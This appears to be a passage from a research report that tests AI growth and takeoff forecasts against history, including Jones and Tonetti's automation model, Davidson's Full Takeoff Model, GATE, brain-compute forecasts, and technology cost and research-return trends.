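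The spread of computers also explains why the formula gives such a low figure for the past. According to the growth accounts described earlier, computers raised American output per hour by roughly 30 percent between 1974 and 2001, far above either 1.8 or 8.5 percent. Overall growth may have stayed near 2 percent because other sources of growth were fading. In a May 2026 talk, Jones suggested that electricity, semiconductors and the internet may have kept growth from slowing. If so, AI might only keep growth at 2 percent for a while longer, a view he called pessimistic but possible.

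### American growth from 1950 to 2023

Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, a research tool in ChatGPT, to measure how far automation had spread. For each sector, they asked it to list at least 100 essential tasks that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. They asked what fraction of each task was automated in each decade and averaged the answers with equal weights. In private business, the automated share was 33 percent in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023, which is an automation rate of about 1.7 percent a year.

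They use this rate to split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − worker improvement)

Baseline growth combines people's improvement at their tasks with the general improvements in Z. Jones and Tonetti estimate it from labour productivity, which grew by 2.3 percent a year after adjusting for changes in labour's share of income. By the formula above, concentrating workers on fewer tasks should have added 2.4 points, leaving a baseline of about −0.1 percent. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital earned 35 percent of income on average, so machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

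This calculation assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with high labour costs first. Jones and Tonetti defend the assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as complex mathematics, are often easy for machines. If the assumption holds, the baseline is at most −0.1 and the gap between machines and people is at least 3.6.

They then ask what would have happened if machines had never moved beyond their 1950 tasks. Machines would have kept improving, but their work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, instead of rising to 42 percent as it did. Their rapid improvement would have applied to an ever smaller part of the economy, and annual TFP growth would have been at least 1.0 percentage point lower. This is how they reach the 87 percent loss mentioned earlier. The calculation holds the pace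 of technical improvement fixed, although researchers would probably have worked on different things if machines could never take on new tasks.

*Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a seminar the two economists gave in February 2026, attributes a lower share, around half of past economic growth, to automation. The two figures may be compatible, since a loss of 1.0 point is 87 percent of TFP growth but only about half of the 2 percent growth in income per person.

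Automation explains a smaller share of growth in the computer industry than in the other industries, even though computers improved the most. The computer industry's TFP grew by 12.8 percent a year between 1987 and 2017. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least 20 percent of that growth, compared with at least 57 percent in motor vehicles. The model doesn't explain the baseline, which accounts for as much as 9.0 points of the computer industry's yearly growth.

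Jones and Tonetti also report how their results for private business change with different assumptions.

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most (% a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead over people, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost in a freeze, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | left blank |

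A loss of 134 percent means that TFP would have fallen. Automation looks important for every σ in the table, but not if the automation rate is halved. At half the rate, machines need only have improved 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying that by capital's average share of income suggests that the blank cell should be around 3 percent. These are minimum figures, so automation could still have mattered more, but the accounts would no longer be evidence that it did.

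ChatGPT's estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A clerk who types figures into a spreadsheet has automated some of the work, but there is no standard way to measure how much. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti described their use of ChatGPT as the key weak link in their results.

### A forecast from 1975

These accounts are a calibration. Jones and Tonetti don't report a retrodiction, but their figures for the share of tasks automated allow a simple one. Between 1950 and 1975, the share of tasks that people still did fell from 67 to 45 percent, a decline of 1.6 percent a year. A forecaster in 1975 could have assumed that this rate would continue. The table compares that forecast with a straight line, which adds the same number of percentage points to the automated share each year.

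| Year | Constant automation rate | Straight line | ChatGPT's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 70% | 77% | 72% |
| 2023 | 79% | 97% | 81% |

The constant rate comes within two points both times, while the straight line is far off by 2023. But ChatGPT estimated all four shares using information about the whole period. When a language model has little information about a decade, it may fill in a smooth curve, which a constant rate would predict well. A fairer test would use automation estimates published in the 1970s.

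Even an accurate forecast of automation would not have predicted growth. According to ChatGPT's figures, the automation rate rose from 1.6 percent a year before 1975 to 1.9 percent between 1975 and 2000. With σ at 0.3 and everything else unchanged, this should have raised productivity growth by about 0.4 points. Instead, productivity growth fell by more than a percentage point in the slowdown described earlier. The accounts can treat this as a fall in baseline growth, but a forecaster in 1975 could not have predicted that fall.

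### Two simulations of the future

To make projections, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. New ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks and raise output, and a fixed share of output funds more research. Research uses ordinary goods and services, so automating production also automates research, with the same σ. This is a strong assumption, because estimates of how easily computing power can replace researchers range from not at all to quite easily, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

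They run the model with two rates of machine improvement. In the first, machines keep the lead in yearly improvement that they have had across private business. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Private business pace | Computer industry pace |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' yearly lead over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in income per person at the start | 2.0% | 4.2% |
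| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | above 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Long run, if human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear | 19% a year | infinite income before 2060 |

At the slower pace, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be if growth stayed at its initial rate. Jones and Tonetti also compare three long-run paths for automation. In one, machines eventually take over every task and growth explodes. In another, people keep 3 percent of tasks forever and growth eventually falls to a low rate. In the third, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it. But at the private business pace, all three paths look the same for about 75 years, so decades of data would not show which is right.

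The long-run result depends on a number they call Φ (capital phi), which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. If Φ is below one and human tasks dwindle without disappearing:

long-run growth = Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ)

At the private business pace, Φ is 0.95, and population growth of 1 percent gives growth of 19 percent a year. If Φ were 0.90, growth would be 9 percent. Growth explodes when Φ is one or above, and at the computer industry pace Φ is 2.06.

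Jones and Tonetti provide an approximation that shows how easily Φ can cross one:

Φ ≈ (0.5% + automation rate ÷ (1 − σ)) ÷ initial growth of total output

With an automation rate of 1.7 percent, a σ of 0.3 and initial growth of 3 percent, Φ is about one. Raising σ to 0.5 increases Φ to 1.3, and growth eventually explodes. Halving the automation rate instead reduces Φ to 0.57 and gives long-run growth of only 1.3 percent a year. The robustness table includes both changes, and the historical record doesn't rule out either.

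The model's fit to the past is also no basis for choosing between the two paces, because both simulations use the same automated shares and the same capital shares since 1950. The private business pace matches the whole economy better, since American income per person has not grown by 4.2 percent a year over any long period. But the faster simulation is based on a guess that AI will make other industries improve like computing. The data show that this hadn't happened by 2023, when they end, but they can't show whether it will happen later.

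The faster simulation isn't an upper limit either. It uses the computer industry's figure for machines' lead over people but leaves out that industry's high baseline growth. If the rest of the economy had that baseline growth too, TFP would grow by nearly 13 percent a year from the start.

### How the numbers have changed

Jones and Tonetti label their paper preliminary, and its main settings have changed several times in 2026.

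| Version | σ | Extra income in 2060 if past patterns continue | Growth in 2040 at the computer industry pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| January paper | 0.5 | 19% | – |
| March paper | 0.3 | 13% | 9.6% |
| May talk | not given | 15% | 13.0% |

A still lower σ of 0.2 appears in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a July response to a later version of the paper that also forecasts 13 percent growth by 2040. Conversable Economist reports that in Jones's summer article, AI that replaces half of the economy's inputs raises GDP by 19 percent, which matches the gain for a σ of 0.2 in the table above.

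The reasons for lowering σ are not very strong. Jones and Tonetti cited a review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues in January for a median estimate of around 0.5, and again in March for a mean of 0.3. Both figures measure how easily capital can replace labour. In the model, this elasticity is an upper limit on σ, because firms can also respond to prices by automating more tasks.

The slow simulation has changed little between versions, which is somewhat reassuring, but this is partly due to the method. Each version sets its other parameters using the same history, so a change in σ partly cancels out for the next few decades. The change has much larger effects later, or if AI departs from historical patterns.

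### Can AI remove the weak links?

Critics mostly accept that weak links limited growth in the past, but they doubt that human labour will remain the weak link. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots to match typical human workers around the end of this decade and economic growth to reach at least 30 percent by 2040. On this view, AI differs from earlier machines because what it learns on one task carries over to others, and this change began about a decade ago, too recently to show in the paper's data. Bayesian Investor cites the growing length of the tasks AI systems can complete, and expects the same progress in physical work.

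Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people seem likely to do for decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs the economy needs in order to grow. Bayesian Investor also says that Jones and Tonetti's growth forecast follows from their model and its assumptions about automation. Most of the disagreement is therefore about when machines will be able to do the remaining tasks, which the history of computers can't settle.

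Bayesian Investor adds that σ stops mattering once humans are no longer the weak links. This is true of labour, because automating every task removes that limit whatever the value of σ. But Bayesian Investor also expects other limits after 2030, including energy, which could hold back growth much as labour did in England once land mattered less.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also criticizes the model's structure, pointing out that it contains nothing specific to AI and would have looked familiar to a growth economist ten years earlier. In the model, research improves machines on all tasks at once, whereas companies have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. The model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI. It also keeps the exponents of the idea equation fixed, although AI might help scientists find and combine earlier work.

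The point about bottlenecks seems the most important of these for a historical test. Jones and Tonetti already assume that expensive human tasks tend to be automated first, so their automation rate reflects some of firms' past effort to automate bottlenecks. But that effort could grow, because when a few human tasks limit output in a very productive economy, the reward for automating them is far larger than any since 1950. The old automation rate may therefore be a poor guide to future automation.

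Coey also suggests adding digital workers, AI systems that companies can build in any number, as a third way to do each task. This would change less than it seems to, because in Jones and Tonetti's model a new way of doing a task has the same effect as a better machine for it. Digital workers would matter if they could do many new tasks at once, or if companies could add them much faster than they add ordinary machines.

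The pace of automation can also matter more than whether bottlenecks remain. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts Jones and Tonetti's work with a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

Jones and Tonetti don't rule out a growth explosion. They treat their two simulations as extremes and expect something in between. In their model, growth eventually takes off unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones supports the slow timing with two examples. It has taken more than 20 years to get from a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency, to today's driverless cars. And in 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are now more of them and they earn more, partly because they do much more than read scans. These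 examples help illustrate weak links, but two cases can't show how typical such delays are. Jones still expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

Within a few years, researchers can start to measure what the two sides disagree about. At the historical automation rate, machines' share of tasks would rise from 81 percent in 2023 to about 83 percent in 2030. If the critics are right about robots, machines will be able to do nearly all the tasks the economy needs by 2030, although firms may take longer to use them.

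## Can compute-driven models be applied to earlier technologies?

Jones and Tonetti base the pace of automation on its historical rate. Compute-driven models calculate it from the computing power that goes into AI, so they can forecast a sharp break with that rate. They are hard to test on earlier technologies because those technologies didn't depend on training runs.

### The Full Takeoff Model

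Davidson treats takeoff as a distance that AI has to cross, the 10,000-fold gap in effective compute between doing a fifth of cognitive tasks and doing them all. For the largest training run at any time:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Software means how efficient algorithms are compared with those of 2020. If algorithms and chips each become twice as good and a developer spends three times as much, effective compute rises twelvefold.

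In the model, investment speeds up once AI can readily do about 6 percent of tasks, because companies and governments "wake up" to its value. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run then triples each year until it reaches a limit. Research follows the idea equation described earlier. Each doubling of all past spending on hardware research gives about five doublings of computation per dollar. For software, the figure is 1.25. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by about five a year at first, and later by about two and a half. At the average pace, crossing the gap takes eight years.

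AI then speeds up its own development. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out separate equations for hardware research, software research and the production of goods and services, each combining people, machines and AI. If AI takes over half of the tasks in software research, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles research output as long as AI keeps pace with them. If AI can do unlimited amounts of its half, output rises eightfold on Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks. Faster research improves the algorithms, which brings the next round of automation forward.

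| Version of the calculation | Years to cross the gap |
|---|---|
| Simple version, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation, best-guess settings | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 runs with varied settings | 3 |

The last step shortens takeoff for two reasons. Davidson excludes settings under which AI would already have automated more than it has, which shrinks the typical gap to about 2,000-fold. He also allows for AI research being easier to automate than other work.

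The evidence for the size of the gap is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more jumps of that size might cross the gap, for a total of about 90,000-fold. Comparisons between brain size and intelligence suggest a gap of only about 100-fold. The predicted length of takeoff depends even more on the total computing needed for full automation. When Davidson lowers his median estimate of that total from 10^36 calculations to about 10^31, the median takeoff falls from 2.9 years to 1.7.

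### How GATE differs

The research group Epoch AI built a related model, *GATE* (2025), which uses Davidson's gap. Within the gap, every tenfold increase in effective compute raises the share of tasks that AI can do by the same amount. If the gap is 10,000-fold, each tenfold increase adds a quarter of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start.

The two models differ most in how they handle investment. Davidson assumes how fast investment grows, using precedents such as American defence and space research after the Second World War. GATE has an imaginary planner who divides the world's output between consumption, chips, research and ordinary machines to maximise the value of consumption over time. The planner can't expand too quickly, because chips cost more when everyone tries to buy them at once.

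GATE also has a weaker feedback loop. Its research equations depend on how much money goes into research, so AI speeds up research by making the economy richer. Potlogea and Ho (2025) point out in *AI and explosive growth redux* that software can't improve explosively in GATE unless the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as over 1,000 percent a year. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected in Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan* that the model in effect ignores AI that works faster or better than people.

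The planner in GATE normally has perfect foresight, which leads to some strange results. With the default settings, the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output. The figure falls to about 15 percent when two optional settings are combined, one that makes the planner uncertain about how much AI can automate and another that weakens the incentive to do research. Epoch AI recommends using GATE to understand how investment, automation and growth affect one another, and advises against treating its numbers as precise predictions.

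### What a historical run would need

No one seems to have published a run of either model on an earlier technology. Davidson's summary, Epoch AI's documentation for GATE, and Greenblatt's review don't mention one. Both models use historical data to calibrate some of their numbers, but that is different from running them on an earlier technology.

A tester would have to replace four parts of a compute-driven model to run it on another technology. Powered flight is a useful example because it had a clear goal and a measurable input.

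| Part of the model | For AI | For powered flight |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Effective compute | Engine power per pound, adjusted for the efficiency of wings and propellers |
| Threshold, knowable in advance | Computing needed to train an AI that can do all cognitive tasks | Power per pound of bird muscle |
| Forecast of the input | Trends in spending, chips and algorithms | Trend in engines up to the cutoff |
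| Feedback loop | AI does AI research | Almost none before the first flights |

GATE's planner has perfect foresight by default, so in a run starting in 1880 it would already know about the aeroplane, which would defeat the purpose of a cutoff date. The tester would have to use the optional uncertainty setting and estimate from letters and journals of the period how likely people thought flight was.

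### Powered flight

An aircraft in level flight has to overcome drag. The power it needs is:

power = weight × speed ÷ (lift-to-drag ratio × propeller efficiency)

An aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio is how many pounds it can hold up for each pound of drag. Suppose an aircraft weighs 750 pounds and flies at 44 feet per second, roughly like the Wright brothers' first airplane. If its lift-to-drag ratio is 8 and its propellers are 75 percent efficient, it needs 10 horsepower. If the ratio is only 4, it needs 20. Better wings reduce the engine power that flight requires, much as better algorithms reduce the computing that AI requires.

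In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), Kokotajlo proposed bird muscle as the threshold for powered flight. Since birds can fly, inventors should have been able to build a flying machine within a few years of engines producing as much power per pound as bird muscle. He made this guess before looking at any data. He then found that the Wrights' engine came close to bird muscle, and he hired an assistant to collect figures for other engines. The resulting chart shows engines improving over time and matching bird muscle at about the time of the first flights. Kokotajlo concludes that engine power determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, and that insight and experiment determined who invented it.

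This is the closest thing to a retrodiction of a compute-driven model, and the match is encouraging. Kokotajlo guessed before he saw the engine data, but he already knew when the aeroplane had arrived. A forecaster in 1890 would have had to choose power per pound from many possible measures and then predict how engines would improve. If power per pound doubled every ten years and the true threshold could have been anywhere from half to twice the figure for bird muscle, the forecast would have spanned 20 years. Kokotajlo calls flight weak evidence about AI and would like to see the same check on other inventions that have a counterpart in nature.

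Samuel Langley's failed attempts to fly in 1903 are evidence against the idea that engines were the main obstacle to flight. Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had a roughly 200-pound engine that produced about 52 horsepower. The Wrights' engine weighed roughly 180 pounds and produced about 12 horsepower, so Langley had about four times as much power per pound. His aircraft crashed into the Potomac River in October and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

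The Wrights had spent years learning to balance and steer gliders before they built an engine, whereas Langley's pilot had no effective way to stop the aircraft from rolling. Control was therefore the most likely missing factor, though the lack of it may not have caused the crashes, which both happened during launch. Langley blamed the launching gear, and others have blamed a weak frame. Either way, a powerful engine wasn't enough. In 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim had built a steam-powered machine that could lift itself and its crew off a track, but he had no workable way to control it in the air.

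Kokotajlo answers that control turned out not to be very difficult, and that more power makes the design problem easier, so even a crude machine could fly with engines a hundred times stronger. Both points may be right. But inventors were already working on control while engines improved, so we can't tell from the record how long flight would have taken if they had waited for the engines before starting. And Langley's fourfold advantage in power didn't make up for the faults in his design.

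The power-to-weight threshold for flight also fell as designers learned more. In 1979 a cyclist pedalled an aircraft, the Gossamer Albatross, across the English Channel while producing roughly a thirtieth as much power per pound as the Wrights' engine, far less than bird muscle produces. Matching bird muscle was a reasonable estimate of what builders needed around 1900, but flight never strictly required it.

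Even a perfect result for flight would leave most of Davidson's model untested. Kokotajlo's threshold concerns when a technology first works, while Davidson's takeoff is the time between two later levels of ability. Testing that would require an estimate of how the share of transport that aircraft could handle rose as engines and wings improved. Early aeroplanes also did almost nothing to help engineers design better engines, so flight can't be used to test the feedback that makes AI's takeoff about two and a half times faster in the model. Computers would be a better test, because engineers have long used them to design new chips.

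### Why slow adoption doesn't settle the question

Davidson measures what AI could readily do, regardless of how quickly people adopt it, so the slow switch to electric motors in American factories is weaker evidence against a three-year takeoff than it seems. Suppose that in 1905 a factory owner could have installed motors at a profit within a year, but waited until 1920. On Davidson's definition, motors could readily do the work in 1905. His model leaves out any delay between developing AI and using it, so he expects AI's effect on the economy to arrive more slowly than its abilities.

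But if the owner needed three years to rebuild the factory, motors could not readily do the work in 1905, however good they were. A tester would need to know why each factory waited. Comparing old factories with new ones could help, because owners of new factories had no old shafts and belts to replace. If new factories gained from motors immediately while old ones took decades, motors were ready and adoption was slow. If even new factories gained nothing for years, either the motors or the knowledge of how to use them wasn't good enough yet.

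The strongest evidence against a model like Davidson's would be a case where an input far exceeded the predicted threshold but the technology still couldn't do the work, even for people eager to use it.

Slow adoption matters more for the feedback loop, because AI can speed up research only if researchers and chip makers use it. Davidson expects short delays for these uses because they face fewer regulations and don't depend on winning over customers. An equivalent check for electricity is how quickly the makers of electrical equipment put motors in their own factories. If they were as slow as everyone else, that would count against his assumption.

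Adoption is a more direct problem for GATE, which predicts actual output. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that GATE doesn't explicitly model how long technologies take to spread. A version for electricity with the same omission would probably predict the productivity gains earlier than they happened.

Some past transitions may also have been slow because the input improved slowly. In Crafts's figures, the yearly cost of a steam horsepower halved about every 53 years between 1760 and 1870. Once investment picks up, Davidson expects computation per dollar to double about every three years at first. At steam's pace, falling costs alone would have taken about 177 years to cross even a tenfold gap. The comparison is rough, because the costs aren't adjusted for inflation and spending on steam also grew, but it shows that a slow transition for steam is compatible with a fast one for AI.

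### Matching computers to the brain

Long before Davidson, forecasters predicted when AI would arrive by estimating when computers would match the brain's computing power. Kokotajlo applied the same approach to flight, but these forecasters published their predictions in advance.

The roboticist Hans Moravec used computing power to forecast human-level AI in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Moravec used the retina to estimate that the brain performs about 10 trillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed, and AI to match people, around 2010. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, within two years of his forecast, but his date for human-level AI was at least sixteen years too early.

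In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 20,000 trillion operations a second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. His figure for the brain was 2,000 times Moravec's. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that difference alone delays the predicted date by about 16 years. Kurzweil also expected computers to keep improving at the same pace for decades after they matched the brain. Around 2004, Yudkowsky asked him why AIs that thought thousands of times faster than people wouldn't speed up that improvement. Kurzweil replied that the trend would continue because of their research. In Davidson's model, by contrast, research by AIs makes progress accelerate.

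In a 2011 interview, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2028, based partly on the growth of computing power. It is too early to judge that forecast.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra produced a more elaborate version, known as Bio Anchors, for Open Philanthropy. She used several comparisons with biology to estimate the computing needed to train an AI as well as to run one. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives her results as a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Davidson built his model on this work.

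Yudkowsky argued that the whole method fails. He said the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can chart the first, but they have no good measure of the second and know almost nothing about the third. An error in any of the three can make the predicted date badly wrong. The history of flight supports this, since the Gossamer Albatross needed far less power than the Wrights' machine.

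Yudkowsky also objected to using the brain as a guide. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Computers use energy very differently from brains, and he argued that they probably use calculations just as differently. The example shows that matching a resource isn't enough by itself, but the comparison with watts is weaker than it looks. There is good evidence that AI systems improve with more computation, and no similar reason to expect them to improve just by using more electricity.

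Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the method is better at setting limits than at picking a date. He treated the estimate as a rough upper limit on how long AI will take, because by the time developers can afford to build AI by brute force, they will probably have built it, either that way or by a cheaper route. Yudkowsky answered that the brute-force route might not work at all. Moravec's estimate failed as an upper limit, because computers passed it without producing human-level AI. Cotra's limit is looser because it includes the computation needed for training.

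Karnofsky also thought Moravec had done impressively well for someone forecasting an unfamiliar technology decades ahead, when most people believed it was far off. That is fair if the alternative was to ignore AI altogether, but a forecast like Moravec's is less helpful to someone who needs to know whether takeoff will start in five years or twenty-five.

Yudkowsky's objection about software is his most useful one for a historical test. Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a task every two to three years. Yudkowsky argued that if this also held in the past, researchers with only the methods of 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a world champion in 2016, with about 8 to 16 times as much computing power as it used. He found this implausible because researchers in 2006 were only beginning to find ways to train neural networks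 with many layers, and their methods could have made little use of the extra computing power.

*GATE* accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges that effective compute treats two kinds of algorithm the same way: those that reduce the compute needed for an existing ability and those that make a new ability possible. In flight, better wings were like the first kind of advance and control was like the second. Alexander's view in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) is that AI has not yet had the kind of upheaval in methods that Yudkowsky expected, so the simplification has caused fewer problems since 2020 than it would have before.

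Davidson's definition also makes the test less strict than Yudkowsky's version. Davidson's estimate of the computing needed with 2020 algorithms allows experts two to five years to experiment with the extra computing power before they design the final training run. Researchers in 2006 with the same opportunity might have discovered how to train deep networks sooner. Nobody can rerun those years, but researchers could run the methods published by 2006 on modern chips and measure how well the resulting programs play Go as computing power increases. If the results levelled off far below AlphaGo's level, the model could be right about 2006 only if a few years of experiments would have produced the missing methods.

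## Do cost trends and returns to research hold up on past technologies?

The parts of a compute-driven model are easier to test on earlier technologies than the whole model. The Full Takeoff Model and similar models rely on three assumptions: computing gets cheaper at a steady rate, more computing brings predictable gains in ability, and research brings progress at a measurable rate. Researchers have checked all three against decades of data.

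### Cost trends

Moore's law began as Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general form of the law is that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule for aircraft in 1936, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Firms can speed up progress by producing more under Wright's law, but not under Moore's law, where cost depends only on time.

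Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four alternatives on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy. They used a rolling cutoff, as Roodman did for world output, and forecast costs after each cutoff. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they left it out of the final comparison.

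The two laws performed almost equally well because production usually grew exponentially. Suppose a product's cost falls by 10 percent a year and its cumulative production doubles every three years. Its cost then falls by 27 percent per doubling, and both laws fit the data perfectly. If production began to double every year, Moore's law would still predict a 10 percent annual fall, while Wright's law would predict 27 percent. An AI takeoff would probably involve a similar surge in production, so the choice between the laws would matter, but past data provide little evidence for making it. Agreement between the laws is also weak evidence that their forecasts are right, because a later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law gave a large error, the other usually erred in the same direction.

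Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. In their main test they used only six years of data for each forecast and made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. They assumed that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so the typical error grows with the forecast horizon:

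typical error in log cost = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from future shocks and the second from error in estimating the trend, so more data reduce only the second.

The squared errors in the test were about twice as large as this formula implies, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond added a correction for this and chose its size to match the errors. With the correction, the model describes the growth of errors well over the full 20 years.

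The example is solar panels, whose cost fell by about 10 percent a year from 1980, reaching $0.82 per watt in 2013. K is 0.15 and m is 33. For 2030, 17 years ahead, the formula gives a typical error of 0.76. The correction raises it to 1.03, a factor of 2.8 in either direction. The table gives results for several years.

| Year | Middle forecast per watt | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.55–$1.00 |
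| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.20–$1.25 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.07–$1.26 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.02–$1.13 |

Panel costs had fallen steadily for three decades, but the model still gives a 5 percent chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

Takeoff models depend on when computing will reach a given price, and that date is easier to forecast for a technology that improves quickly. Transistor costs fell by about 39 percent a year, with larger yearly shocks than solar panel costs. With the same method, ten-year forecasts of transistor costs are typically off by a factor of about three, but at that pace this is only 2.3 years of progress. Ten-year forecasts for solar panels are typically off by a factor of two, which is about seven years of progress at their slower pace.

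These tests make forecasting look somewhat easier than it was. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no clear improvement over their full records, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. A forecaster at the cutoff would not have known which ones to drop. Forecasts can also be too pessimistic. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) describes a 2021 comparison of expert forecasts and cost laws for six energy technologies, in which all the methods tended to predict that costs would fall more slowly than they did.

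### Gains from more computing

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) measured how much extra computing power improved performance in five fields. It fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, then attributed the share of the variation that the line explained to computing and the rest to other factors, including better algorithms.

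| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Variation explained, using changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 24% |
| Temperature, three days ahead | error 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 37% |
| Temperature, seven days ahead | error 0.30°F smaller | 73% | 3% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 95% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | success rate 43 percentage points higher | 85% | 18% |

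A chess player rated 242 points above an opponent can expect to score about 80 percent of the available points. In each field, multiplying computing by ten adds a roughly fixed amount of performance, so steady progress requires exponential growth in computing. GATE assumes the same pattern for the share of tasks that AI can do, and these results give that assumption some support. But Thompson and colleagues fitted their lines to the whole record, rather than fitting them to data from before a cutoff date and forecasting what came after.

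The high shares in the third column probably overstate computing's role, because algorithms improved over the same decades and the method attributes to computing any gain that rose in step with it. The last column removes shared trends by comparing changes from one observation to the next, and most of the shares are much lower. Thompson and colleagues point out that this test is demanding, because programmers may need time to make full use of a new machine. The protein result comes from only five systems. For oil, they planned to study four companies but dropped three because the data were too sparse or implausible.

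Experiments that change only the computing power are better evidence of cause and effect. When the Rosetta@home project varied the computing power used to predict protein structures, more computing power gave better predictions. The size of the gain is unclear, because the paper's text reports 3 to 8 percent per tenfold increase in computing power, while its regression results are about a tenth of that.

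The IBM team behind the chess computer Deep Blue made something close to a forecast when it planned the hardware to beat Garry Kasparov. It expected 200 rating points from each tenfold increase in speed, close to the 242 in the historical data. Thompson and colleagues cite a test which found that a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have matched Kasparov. Deep Blue did so years later with far more computing power. Better algorithms could therefore substitute for hardware in chess, as the concept of effective compute requires.

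### Returns to research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that research effort had risen substantially across many industries, products and firms, while progress per researcher had fallen sharply. Doubling the density of a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Economists often summarise such results with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times a technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research input. In the idea equation, r equals λ/(1 − φ). For chips, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. At one doubling every two years, density doubled about 22 times in 45 years, so r is roughly five. Each doubling of research still led to a great deal of progress, even though ideas got harder to find.

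This calculation estimates r by dividing the technology's growth by the growth of research, which can be misleading. A field with a constant number of researchers would still make some progress, but the calculation would divide by zero and give an infinite r. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares this calculation with statistical methods that use more of the data or allow for random variation.

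| Field | Estimated r | 90 percent range | r from dividing growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| American TFP | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 | 0.27 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 | 2.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers, for logic problems | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |

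The first two ranges are approximations from the standard errors. Each of the last four rows uses a single average rate of improvement, so the results depend heavily on the starting assumptions.

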